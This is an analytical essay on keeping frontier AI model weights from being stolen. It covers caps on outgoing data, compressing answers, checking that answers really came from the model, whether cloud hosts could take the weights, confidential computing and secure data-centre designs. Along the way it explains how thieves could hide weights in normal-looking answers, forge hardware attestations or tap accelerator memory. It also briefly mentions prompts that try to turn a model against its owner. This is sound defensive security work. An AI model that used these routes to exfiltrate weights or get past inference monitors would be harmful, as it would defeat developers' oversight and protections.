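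The table leaves out thieves who walk out with a disk, whom a cap doesn't slow. If each site also has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of physical theft, thirty sites add about 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of loss and one site adds 0.1. For quick defenders, the total is then about 3 per cent with thirty sites and 0.9 per cent with one, so the single site is safer again. Greenblatt was content with this kind of result. Forcing thieves to come in person rules out most of them, and the developer can then concentrate on guarding its buildings, which is a reason to have few sites.

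Caps may also lead developers to ship models on disks. A developer has to get each new model to every site, and a site capped at 80 GB a day would take 12.5 days to send one copy of a 1,000 GB model. The developer could make an exception to the cap, which a thief might exploit, or ship encrypted disks, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires for transfers too large for its limit. With thirty sites and a new model every two months, shipping disks would mean 180 deliveries a year.

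### Compressing the answers

A developer with few sites can also lower the caps on outgoing data by compressing its models' answers. This doesn't help a thief, because compressing customers' text doesn't shrink the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of compressing answers. Two of the five researchers worked at Anthropic.

The first method compresses answers without losing any information. The secured site and a machine outside it both run the same small language model, which predicts the next token of the answer. The site sends only a fraction of a bit when the prediction is good, and more when it is poor. With a general-purpose small model, chat answers shrank to 18 per cent of their original size. Adding small extensions trained on particular subjects, such as medicine or mathematics, reduced this to 9 per cent, or about 10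 per cent when the system had to choose the extension from the prompt alone.

In the second method, the large model rewrites its answer as briefly as it can while keeping enough for a reader to infer the correct result, and the site compresses the short version. On mathematics and programming problems, this cut the data to between 3.4 and 3.9 per cent. Writing ten ordinary answers and sending the most compressible one cut it only to 6.3 per cent.

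The third resembles the game of twenty questions. A small model outside the secured site attempts the problem, then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The large model answers them, and the small one revises its solution. The secured site can run its own copy of the small model to work out what it would ask, so the questions don't have to be sent. The site sends out only ten bits, compared with about 18,000 for a typical full answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

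The table applies these results to the single site with 800 GB of daily traffic. The ratios come from different kinds of text, so they give only a rough scale of the gain.

| Method | Size after compression | Days to leak 1,000 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.25 |
| Ordinary file compression (gzip) | About 33% | 4 |
| Small model, no extensions | 18% | 7 |
| Small model, extension chosen from the prompt | 10% | 12.5 |
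| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.4–3.9% | 32–37 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.4% | More than 300, if it always worked |

The method doesn't always work. Rinberg and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the large one, and tested them on problems that Haiku got wrong on its own and a larger Claude model got right. After ten answers from Opus, Haiku solved 23 to 72 per cent of the problems in the easier sets and 7 to 38 per cent in the harder ones. The 72 per cent comes from a set of only 12 problems.

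Much of that improvement did not depend on Opus. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions, so no information crossed the boundary. It did nearly as well on most sets and better on AIME, where it solved 10.8 per cent of the problems with its own answers and 6.9 per cent with Opus's. The exchange seems to help mainly by making the small model check its work. When a solution started from a mistake, Haiku sometimes asked about each step, got a "yes" every time and kept the mistake.

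Rinberg says this method is not ready for use and that silent errors would be unacceptable in most sensitive settings. Short rewrites have a milder version of the same weakness. They may suit a customer who wants the answer to a calculation, but not one who needs the exact text of a contract or a long program.

Lossless compression offers the most plausible gain for now. It needs extra computing on both sides, and the machine outside has to hold the weights of the small model, so the developer must be able to accept losing that model. The relays that companies place near their users would be well suited to running it. To keep chats feeling quick, the site would also have to send each answer in small batches. Greenblatt suggested about ten tokens at a time.

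Cutting one site's outgoing data tenfold gives the same 12.5 days as dividing the traffic between ten sites, without requiring nine more buildings. In the example with quick defenders, the chance of losing the weights over the network falls to about 0.06 per cent a year, a tenth of the figure for ten sites.

### Checking that the model wrote the answers

A cap on outgoing data can't go below what customers need, so a thief who controls a server might still hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal. If the developer could check that each answer came from its model, the thief could hide very little data this way.

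Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues base their check on a model's output being less random than it looks. A model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. That number comes from a seed, a starting value that the operator can record. Running the same model on the same prompt with the same seed should give the same answer. Small rounding differences between chips and workloads occasionally change the result, but for about 98 per cent of tokens there is only one plausible choice.

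Their system has three parts:

1. A server at the boundary records every prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. A separate, isolated machine takes a random sample of these records and runs them through a trusted copy of the model. It scores how likely each token is, given the seed and normal rounding errors.
3. The security team investigates answers with too many unlikely tokens.

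Checking an answer takes less compute than writing one, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass but must write a new one token by token. The sample can also be small. Suppose a service sends out 1 TB a day as 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes each, and a thief has altered 1 per cent of them. Checking one message in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 altered ones a day.

The researchers tested the scoring on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chats and answers of up to 500 tokens. They calculated an upper limit on the leak instead of staging a theft, by counting the tokens that the check would have accepted at each point and assuming that a thief could exploit every one of these choices. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model, the limit was under 0.5 per cent of what the thief could otherwise have sent, so a theft would take at least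 200 times as long.

The false-alarm rate at that setting was about 0.01 per cent. (The abstract gives a figure a hundred times higher, apparently because a percent sign is missing.) If the rate is per token, as the method suggests, about one in twenty legitimate 500-token answers would contain a flagged token. A security team couldn't investigate every flagged answer and would have to look for patterns across users, machines or sites. The researchers leave open how to combine the scores, since nobody knows in advance how a thief will spread the leak. With many sites, the team would need to compare results across them, because a thief could keep the leak at each site too small to stand out.

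The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. Thieves must be unable to tamper with the log or the checking machine, or to predict which answers the machine will sample, and they must have no other way to get data out, such as a disk or a signal leaking from the hardware. The tests also did not cover speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one. A thief might also find prompts that leave more choice in the answer than ordinary chats do. The models tested were tiny by frontier standards, although Anthropic reported in October 2026 that a prototype of such a check was running on its production service.

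The checking machine also needs the weights, so a developer that adopts this defence adds at least one copy of them, though that copy is well isolated and never has to handle customer requests.

A thief who doesn't mind being caught can send data at the full rate the cap allows, so the cap determines how long the defenders have to stop the theft. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to send less than the check would detect. With three sites and enough spare capacity for one to fail, compressing the answers tenfold would give the defenders 25 days to stop an open theft at one site. If the check worked as well on a frontier model as on Qwen, a hidden theft at the same site would take about two years, by which time newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one. Spreading the traffic over thirty sites would extend that to about twenty years, but the extra time would be of no practical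 use, and there would be 27 more buildings from which someone could carry out the weights on a disk.

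## Whether the company that hosts the weights can be kept from taking them

Caps on outgoing data don't stop someone who opens a server and takes the weights out by hand. The people with the easiest access to the servers work for the company that runs the building, which for Claude is often Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three also develop their own AI models. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka argued that Anthropic had promised to keep its weights safe from these companies and probably could not. He published the post on LessWrong, the internet forum he runs, and two Anthropic employees replied there.

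### A promise about corporate spies

The promise comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a set of voluntary rules for models that could contribute to catastrophes. The version that took effect in May 2025 names the attackers that AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections should withstand, including criminal hackers, terrorists, internal employees and "corporate espionage teams".

Habryka's argument has five steps:

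1. A model's weights are at most as secure as the machines of the company that hosts them.
2. Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each have one.
3. Ordinary data centres belonging to all three hold the weights of Claude models that need ASL-3 protection.
4. If a senior executive approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could also alter the entry logs, or have a new copy of the model sent to a different machine.
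5. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

If all five are true, Anthropic was breaking its own policy.

The policy also excluded about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can invent new hacking methods. Habryka didn't think this exclusion covered the hosts, because their staff wouldn't need new methods and a list that included Amazon and Google would have to include many more than ten organisations.

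The evidence for the third step is weak, because Habryka inferred it from the regions where customers can buy Claude, and a region can accept requests without holding any weights. But the argument requires only one suitable data centre at one of the companies. The fourth step is a guess about arrangements that Anthropic keeps secret. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras in these buildings, or entry logs that the host could not alter. Habryka based the fifth step on the long history of physical attacks on computers, and on a paper by Anthropic and a security company about protections, most of which are not standard practice in data centres.

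Habryka's complaint was that a company should follow the policy it publishes. Habryka did not consider the arrangement especially reckless, and was not sure that better security at Anthropic would be good for the world.

### Two answers from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections wherever it deploys models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant no host could extract the weights, even with an executive's approval. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that a 14 May 2025 change to the policy had dealt with the concern.

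That change excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 has to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, likewise wrote that the policy no longer covered a theft ordered by a host's executives. He doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft until AI is far more capable. With 2025-level models, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and thought that stopping most opportunistic thieves would contain that danger.

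Clinton and Karnofsky could both be right, but their answers are reassuring in different ways. Clinton's would mean that the weights are as well protected in the cloud as anywhere else, and Karnofsky's would mean that the protections weren't required to stop this kind of thief anywhere.

### Who counts as an insider

The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who can request temporary access. It does not say whether the insider has to work for Anthropic.

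Karnofsky took the term to include people at partner companies, and cited a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Habryka had discussed the policy with 5 to 15 people, many of whom knew something about security, and had met nobody outside Anthropic who found Karnofsky's reading natural.

The text favours Habryka's reading. The definition is in a footnote to the words "internal employees". In the policy's record of changes, Anthropic justified the exclusion on the grounds that only a small number of employees might be able to steal a model, which is a point about its own staff. Another clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the security criteria in a partner's environment. That clause would achieve much less if the exclusion covered most of the partner's technical staff.

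Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading exempts 2,000 to 3,000 people and the narrower one 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that most of those exempted would still be Anthropic's own people, because few people at the partners have authorised access to the weights. But the footnote concerns access to the systems that process the weights, which a technician can have without permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

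Later in the exchange, Karnofsky said that the attackers ASL-3 should stop include partner employees who can reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. On this reading, the May change does not settle the dispute, which depends on whether these employees could extract the weights. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, and guessed that they would find it quite difficult. Habryka guessed that many of them could do it. Neither had details of how the hosts protect Claude.

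Another commenter pointed out that exempting many insiders of any kind may also weaken a company's protection against criminals, who often break in by taking over an insider's account.

### Would a host try it?

Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that one of them would decide within a year that trying to steal a competitor's weights was worth the risk.

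The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with Habryka on Twitter, put the chance that Microsoft had such a team close to zero. He argued that stealing from a customer would be a serious crime, that executives could go to prison, and that the company would never fully recover. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers had cheated on emissions tests with less to gain, and gave an example of when theft might pay. He supposed that 30 per cent of Microsoft's value depends on having the best model, that stolen weights would make this 10 percentage points more likely, and that the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent. The expected gain is then 3 per cent of the company's value, so the theft pays if getting caught would cost less than 30 per cent of it. Hodak objected that executives who might go to prison don't make this calculation.

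The hosts also have a commercial reason not to take Claude's weights, since all three resell Claude and have invested in Anthropic. But the weights could be taken through a host that didn't want them. A government could order the company to hand them over, or a foreign intelligence service could recruit one of its managers. The physical access would be much the same as if the company took the weights for itself.

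### What the policy has said since

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped the disputed text. The July 2026 version has no list of attackers for ASL-3, no definition of an insider and no clause on third-party environments. It contains almost nothing about hosts, although the officer in charge of the policy must still review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships.

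Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. For example, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could replace its entire research staff.

One of these recommendations, a credible safety regime covering the whole industry, would matter for hosts because the companies under it would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. Anthropic could then stop defending its weights against Google, which hosts Claude and also develops frontier models.

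Karnofsky wrote in 2025 that the policy was probably too detailed and promised to argue for a clearer or revised version. The new policy removes the ambiguity about insiders but does not clarify which reading of the old one was right.

The new policy also requires regular risk reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February and lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. That month the company still excluded some insiders, in much the same words Habryka had objected to. In August it warned that security varies among its new computing providers, which comes close to conceding the first step of Habryka's argument.

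### How confidential computing works

A developer would not have to trust its host if the host's machines could run a model that nobody at the host could read. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible. It uses hardware that sets aside a protected area, whose memory even the machine's own operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), the paper that Habryka cited, describes how to run a model this way. Pattern Labs is an AI security company. A typical start-up would go like this:

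1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the files in ordinary cloud storage. The host can copy the files but can't read them.
2. The host starts a loading program in the protected area of one of its machines. The program itself contains no secrets.
3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and of the software that started the machine. It signs these fingerprints, along with a public key that the program has just created. The signed record is called an attestation.
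4. The program sends the attestation, through the host, to a key service that holds the key to the weights. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program.
5. If they match, the service encrypts the key so that only this program can open it, and sends it back through the host.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and begins to answer requests.

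If an administrator at the host adds a line to the loading program that saves the decrypted weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. If the administrator instead starts the approved program and then tries to read its memory, the hardware blocks the attempt.

Large models run mostly on AI accelerators, which are separate from a machine's main processor, so the protection has to extend to them. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protected mode and can receive the weights encrypted. Engineers can also attach an accelerator without such a mode to the main processor's protected area, but the weights then travel between the two unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this method "not airtight".

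They do not cover the connections between accelerators. This is a large gap for a frontier model, because its weights are spread over many chips that constantly exchange data.

### Who holds the key and who writes the program

The host's own key service is the most convenient option, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell one. But the host has physical and network access to that service, so it could bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing one rule.

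The developer can instead run the key service on its own machines, but building a secure one is difficult, and the host's machines have to reach it over an outside network. A third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it out. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. In some current systems the protected area has no permanent storage, so the program holding the key has to stay running. For an especially dangerous model, the developer could also connect the key service only when a machine needs to load the weights.

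The loading program raises a similar problem. If the host builds it, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't leak the weights, and if the developer builds it, customers can't be sure that it doesn't leak their prompts. One solution is to let everyone read the source code and build the program independently, then check that their builds are identical. On Bedrock, AWS runs the inference software in accounts that Anthropic can't enter, so Anthropic would need a check like this to know what the software does with the weights.

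The developer also has to withdraw its approval from old versions of the program. Otherwise a thief could start an outdated version with a known flaw, receive the key as usual, and use the flaw to get the weights.

AWS makes the unusually strong claim that its Nitro System, the custom hardware and software beneath its cloud machines, gives AWS operators no way to read customers' data. Another commenter, who like Clinton disagreed with Habryka, cited this claim and a review by the security company NCC Group, which found no gaps that would undermine it. The review is good evidence that a single dishonest administrator would fail to read the data, but weaker evidence that a team with an executive's backing would fail, because AWS designs the system, writes its software and controls the buildings.

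### When the operator can open the machine

Confidential computing protects much better against software attacks than against physical attacks on the machine. Intel and AMD, whose processors provide many of the protected areas in cloud servers, say their products are not meant to stop attacks that use physical equipment on the memory. NVIDIA says the same of sophisticated physical attacks on its Hopper accelerators, which include the H100.

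*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, control which programs can read the accelerator's memory but do not encrypt its contents. The chip has to read the weights for every token, and encryption would slow it down too much. The memory is in the same package as the chip, which makes it harder to tap than an ordinary memory module. Still, a host that owns thousands of identical accelerators can afford to ruin some of them while learning to tap the memory.

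In 2025, several university teams showed that the exclusions matter by defeating the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors with fairly cheap equipment connected to a server's memory. One team, in work called TEE.fail, extracted keys that processors use to sign attestations and used them to undermine attestation for NVIDIA's accelerators as well. Intel and AMD replied that such attacks were outside the scope of their products.

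A stolen signing key can do more damage than reading one machine's memory. Someone who has the key can make an unprotected machine produce an attestation that looks genuine, and the key service will then send that machine the key to the weights. Breaking into a single processor in one building may therefore be enough to steal the weights. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting attestations only from a list of individual machines. But an attestation doesn't show where a machine is, so the developer has to rely on the host or on its own inspectors for each machine's location.

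For SL4 and SL5, RAND requires protected areas that resist physical attacks. Hardware whose makers exclude such attacks from their threat model can't meet this requirement alone, so the operator has to add guards, cameras and locked cabinets. These measures can stop a lone technician but do little if the company that employs the guards tries to take the weights.

Confidential computing also adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent to a model's response times, according to measurements that Jain and colleagues cite. They say that most inference runs without it.

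### CloakLM

Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed CloakLM, which needs no special hardware, to make a stolen copy of an accelerator's memory hard to use. Serving programs normally keep a model's layers in order, in long unbroken stretches of memory, so a thief with a raw copy can work out which part is which. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters each one across memory in 2-megabyte pieces. It also fills the spare capacity of the connection between the accelerator and the rest of the machine with meaningless traffic, which leaves a thief less bandwidth for copying data out.

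The researchers tested it on NVIDIA L40S accelerators with open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters.

| Measure | Normal serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in unbroken stretches | 91–96% | About 2% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a raw copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | No more than about 64 MB |
| Time to copy out 48 GB | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
| Extra time to load the model | None | About 1.1 seconds per GB |
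| Effect on the speed of answers | None | None measurable |

The last result holds if the program reshuffles the memory no more than about once every thousand steps. Loading a model the size of Kimi K3 would take almost half an hour if all its weights crossed one connection, but in practice the chips load their shares in parallel.

They also tested CloakLM against a thief who listens to the connection while the model loads. They lacked the equipment for a real attack, so they simulated one on a small classifier that sorts inputs into two groups. Without protection, the thief recovered a perfect copy of the model. With the layers shuffled, the copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, no better than chance.

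These results do not rebut Habryka's argument, because CloakLM works only if the host's operating system, its drivers and the software that divides a machine between customers are trustworthy. Anyone who controls them, as AWS does on Bedrock, can look up where each piece of the model is. CloakLM is more useful against another customer in the same data centre, or a technician who can attach a device but has no administrator rights.

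Even against these thieves, the scheme mainly delays the theft. At the slower rate, a thief could send out Kimi K3's weights through one connection in a little over four hours. The scattered pieces also remain readable, and the thief in the memory test simply tried many orderings. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually get around the scheme, and aim only to make theft expensive.

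### How good the hardware would have to be

The number and ownership of sites would matter less if protected hardware could withstand a host that keeps a machine for months and breaks others for practice. The hardware would have to encrypt the accelerators' memory and the connections between accelerators. A key extracted from one machine should not work on any other. The developer would also have to control the key service and approve every version of the program that loads the weights.

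The simple risk model shows roughly how much this would change. The earlier example with several operators had a yearly risk of 5 per cent common to all sites, 0.1 per cent for each site and 2 per cent for each operator. Suppose good hardware cuts the site and operator risks to a tenth of those values, but each type of chip adds a 1 per cent risk that someone gets through its protection and steals the weights. All these numbers are invented.

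| Hardware | Yearly chance of loss: thirty sites, four operators | Yearly chance of loss: three sites, one operator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% | 7% |
| Protected, one type of chip | 7% | 6% |
| Protected, three types of chip | 9% | 8% |

Moving to three sites and one operator halves the risk with ordinary hardware but lowers it by only about a percentage point with protected hardware. Protecting all thirty sites with one type of chip reduces the risk about as much as closing 27 of them and dropping three operators.

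Today's hardware may already achieve the tenfold cut against remote administrators and thieves who take over their accounts. It probably doesn't against the host's own engineers, given the attacks that manufacturers say they don't protect against. A developer that mainly fears the first group could therefore serve from many sites with some confidence, provided that it actually uses the protection and holds the keys itself, but one that fears the host's engineers still has to consider who owns the sites.

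Using several types of chip makes the weights harder to protect, as the last row of the table shows. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA's accelerators, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Each type needs its own loading program, attestation checks and repairs when someone finds a flaw. A thief needs to defeat the protections on only one type, because they all run the same weights.

Mixed hardware can also leave gaps in protection within a single replica. Jain and colleagues point out that one unprotected machine breaks the guarantee for a model spread over several machines. The largest group of accelerators that NVIDIA can protect as a unit is one Vera Rubin rack, and that protection does not cover the connections between racks.

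An attestation is only as trustworthy as the company that makes the hardware and guards its signing keys. NVIDIA does not run the data centres of Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so its signature gives Anthropic some independent evidence about what those hosts are doing. When Claude runs on a TPU in Google's cloud, Google both designs the chip and runs the data centre, so Google itself would have to attest that the weights are protected from Google.

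## Serving from a few highly secured sites

A developer that doesn't trust its hosts' hardware could move the weights of its best models to a few sites built to keep everyone else out. The SL5 Task Force published a draft standard for such sites in March 2026, and RAND published a design for a secure inference data centre that August. Neither group was planning for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so a developer would have to adapt either design to serve the public.

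### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The task force is a non-profit group started in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from the frontier AI companies. Its goal is that by 2028 or 2029 those companies will be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and the vetting of staff. The draft is a supplement to NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and NIST included a talk on it in a July workshop on AI data centres (NIST, 2026).

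The design puts one network inside another. The developer uses the outer one, the SL5 Network, to train models, do research and run models for its own staff. It is air-gapped from the outside world, but encrypted links can join several buildings within it, including an office in San Francisco. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different makers, in case one has a flaw.

The Weight Enclaves, inside this network, hold the weights of "covered models", those the developer decides are capable enough to include. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different facilities, but no network may connect them directly. Hardware caps the data leaving each enclave, and anything too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Only tested and signed programs may run inside, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

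The buildings follow rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, radio-shielded shell, usually without windows. Staff enter through interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. Two people with the highest of five clearance levels must be present at all times, and they escort everyone else.

An experiment might run like this:

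1. A researcher in a shielded office asks the model to design an experiment.
2. The request travels over the SL5 Network to an enclave, where the model works out a plan.
3. The enclave discards the model's reasoning and sends out only the finished plan and code, which saves room under the cap.
4. A confined machine outside the enclave runs the code, so untested programs never run next to the weights.
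5. The results go back to the model, which plans the next experiment.

Serving from a few highly secured sites suits a company whose models do much of its research. Thiergart and colleagues call this a primary use case, and they expect such a company to earn more by using its models to speed up research than by serving them to customers.

### What the draft leaves for customers

In its catalogue, NIST tells organisations to separate the publicly accessible parts of a system from the rest. The draft marks the choice of separation method as not applicable because the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. A developer that followed the draft exactly could not use a covered model to answer customers' requests over the internet. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the task force, had earlier said in *Security*, the FAR.AI talk, that it was an open question whether inference could continue at all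 at SL5.

The developer could get around this by deciding that the model it sells is not a covered model, serving it from ordinary sites, and keeping only its unreleased models in enclaves. Otherwise it would have to open a guarded path from the internet to the enclave, which would conflict with the air gap and make other parts of the design harder to maintain.

Serving the public from these sites would probably strain the cap on outgoing data first. Thiergart and colleagues assume that a covered model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and say that a developer needs other controls if it isn't. Suppose a research staff needs 1 GB of text a day, which is hundreds of millions of tokens. A thief who used that whole allowance would take 1,000 days to send out 1,000 GB of weights. If one site's cap were high enough for the 800 GB of daily answers in the earlier example, the thief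 could do it in 1.25 days.

Customers' prompts would be a second difficulty. The draft treats all outside data as potentially hostile, because a prompt can contain instructions meant to turn the model against its owner. New data has to wait in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people then review all or some of what the screening flags. If a service received a billion requests a day and the screening flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have 100,000 prompts to read each day. At five minutes per prompt, that would take about 1,000 people working full time. The developer could review only a sample, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

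The draft offers limited support for serving the world from three sites. It sets no maximum number of enclaves, and it confines each one to a single facility because it treats long-distance links as untrustworthy. It leaves open whether those links can be secured against attacks by states.

### RAND's inference data centre

RAND designed a building that only runs finished models. Because no training or research happens there, the operator can leave out much of the software a data centre normally needs, which gives an attacker fewer programs to exploit.

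Partitioning divides the system into compartments, so that an intruder who takes over the part that receives requests has not yet reached the part that holds the weights. One-way links, called data diodes, carry data between compartments. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so no software command can make it carry data backwards. RAND applies formal verification to the protocols that move data between compartments and to other critical components. This means proving mathematically that a program or circuit follows its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. These proofs are laborious, which is a strong reason to keep the critical parts small.

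A request could pass through such a building in four steps:

1. A gateway outside receives the customer's prompt and converts it to plain text in a fixed format.
2. A diode carries the text inwards.
3. A verified component checks the format and hands the text to the compartment where the model runs.
4. The answer leaves through a second diode, which points outwards.

On an ordinary connection, an intruder can send a command and read the reply over the same link. With separate diodes for incoming and outgoing data, the command would have to pass as an acceptable prompt and any reply as an acceptable answer. The outward diode can still carry stolen weights disguised as answers, so the operator also needs to cap outgoing data and check what the answers contain.

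In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), Comer (RAND) and Young list the choices they made when planning an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. The last column of the table adds the likely effect of each choice on a service open to the public.

| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | Likely effect on a public service |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Tolerates delay and works intermittently | Poor for live chat, agents and voice |
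| Software | Fixed, with no networking | Improvements arrive slowly |
| Design | Custom-made for one purpose | Existing cloud sites are hard to convert |
| Deliveries | Restricted | Repairs and expansion take longer |
| Staff | As few on site as possible | Broken machines may stand idle |

Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited benefit. This weakens the case for a developer picking its three best cloud regions and fortifying them.

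These limits explain why RAND recommends its centres mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence analyst may be willing to wait ten minutes for an answer and use the same model for a year. Some commercial work is similar, such as searching a company's software for security flaws overnight. Pilots could provide figures, not yet publicly available, on how much an answer from such a centre costs and how long it takes.

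### Anthropic's experiments with isolation

Anthropic has tried parts of this itself. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists a project to find out how the company's work would change under extreme security. On 5 May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

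By 19 October, the company had built a prototype of its main workflows under such conditions and was running work in test environments to measure the loss of productivity. It had looked at which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It had listed the controls it would need and begun to install them in its real systems. But it had not given the test environments matching physical protection, because it put other work first. It said it planned to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

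The October plan may be consistent with the doubts raised in May, because isolating inference is easier than isolating a whole company. A finished model can run on stable software, while researchers constantly change their code. Anthropic has not said whether the isolated systems will serve customers or only its own staff, and it has not published a figure for the productivity lost to isolation.

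Anthropic finds it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The task force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's page, says that on the default path SL5 will probably come later than automated AI research. If these expectations are right, the models that most need SL5 sites will exist for a year or more before those sites are ready.

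### Whether three to five campuses could carry the load

Developers don't publish how much computing they use to serve customers, but the scale can be estimated. Suppose one developer uses a model the size of Kimi K3 to process 10 quadrillion tokens a month, ten times as many as Google's models were processing in July 2025.

1. Ten quadrillion tokens a month is about 3.9 billion a second.
2. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. With 104 billion active parameters, the whole service needs about 8 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
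3. A rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 chips can perform at most 1.44 × 10¹⁸ low-precision operations a second, according to VentureBeat. Serving usually achieves only a fraction of the maximum. At 10 per cent, the service needs about 5,600 racks.
4. If each rack draws 180 kilowatts, cooling included, they need about 1 gigawatt (GW).

The 10 per cent and the 180 kilowatts are assumptions, and either could be off by a factor of two. The table adds further requirements one at a time.

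| Requirement | Power needed |
|---|---|
| Average demand, as above | 1 GW |
| Also enough for peaks of twice the average | 2 GW |
| Also a model with four times as many active parameters | 8 GW |
| Also enough to carry on if one of five sites fails | 10 GW |
| The same if one of three sites fails | 12 GW |

Large AI data centres often need gigawatts of electricity, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). If the largest campuses have 1 to 2 GW each, three to five of them provide 3 to 10 GW. That is plenty for a model like Kimi K3, even at peak times. The much larger model would need five campuses of 2 GW each, and even those would barely be enough.

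By a rough estimate, two large campuses could have held all of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025. The company put that capacity at about 1.9 GW for training and research as well as serving, roughly three times the 2024 figure. If capacity tripled again in 2026, it would reach nearly 6 GW, enough to fill three campuses of 2 GW or five of about 1.2 GW.

Newer chips help. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Rubin racks have 2.5 times the computing power of its GB300 racks. But the newer racks also draw more power, and demand may grow faster than the chips improve.

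Three to five of the largest campuses therefore probably have enough electricity to serve one developer's worldwide demand at 2026 levels. The developer would have to find other places for the work those campuses do now, including training and other companies' work. Its remaining data centres could still run less sensitive models and any research that doesn't need the weights.

Securing the campuses would be harder than finding the power. Thiergart and colleagues say a company can't add SL5 protections to a site at short notice, so the developer might have to build new sites. Brookings notes that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, and that some counties have stopped approving data centres.

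Maintenance would need many trusted people. The 5,600 racks in the example contain about 400,000 chips. If 5 per cent of those needed repair in a year, technicians would carry out about 55 repairs a day, each with two people of the highest clearance present. The developer could let broken chips accumulate and repair them in batches, but it would then have to buy more spares.

### American export rules

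Export law can also influence where weights go. The United States first tried to control their export with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the US Congress's auditor, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it.

The rule required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A model is closed if its developer has not published the weights. Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export the weights without a licence, except to countries under an American arms embargo, as *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025) explains. These companies had to store the weights in a facility that met set security guidelines, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). Closed models weaker than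 the best open ones were exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

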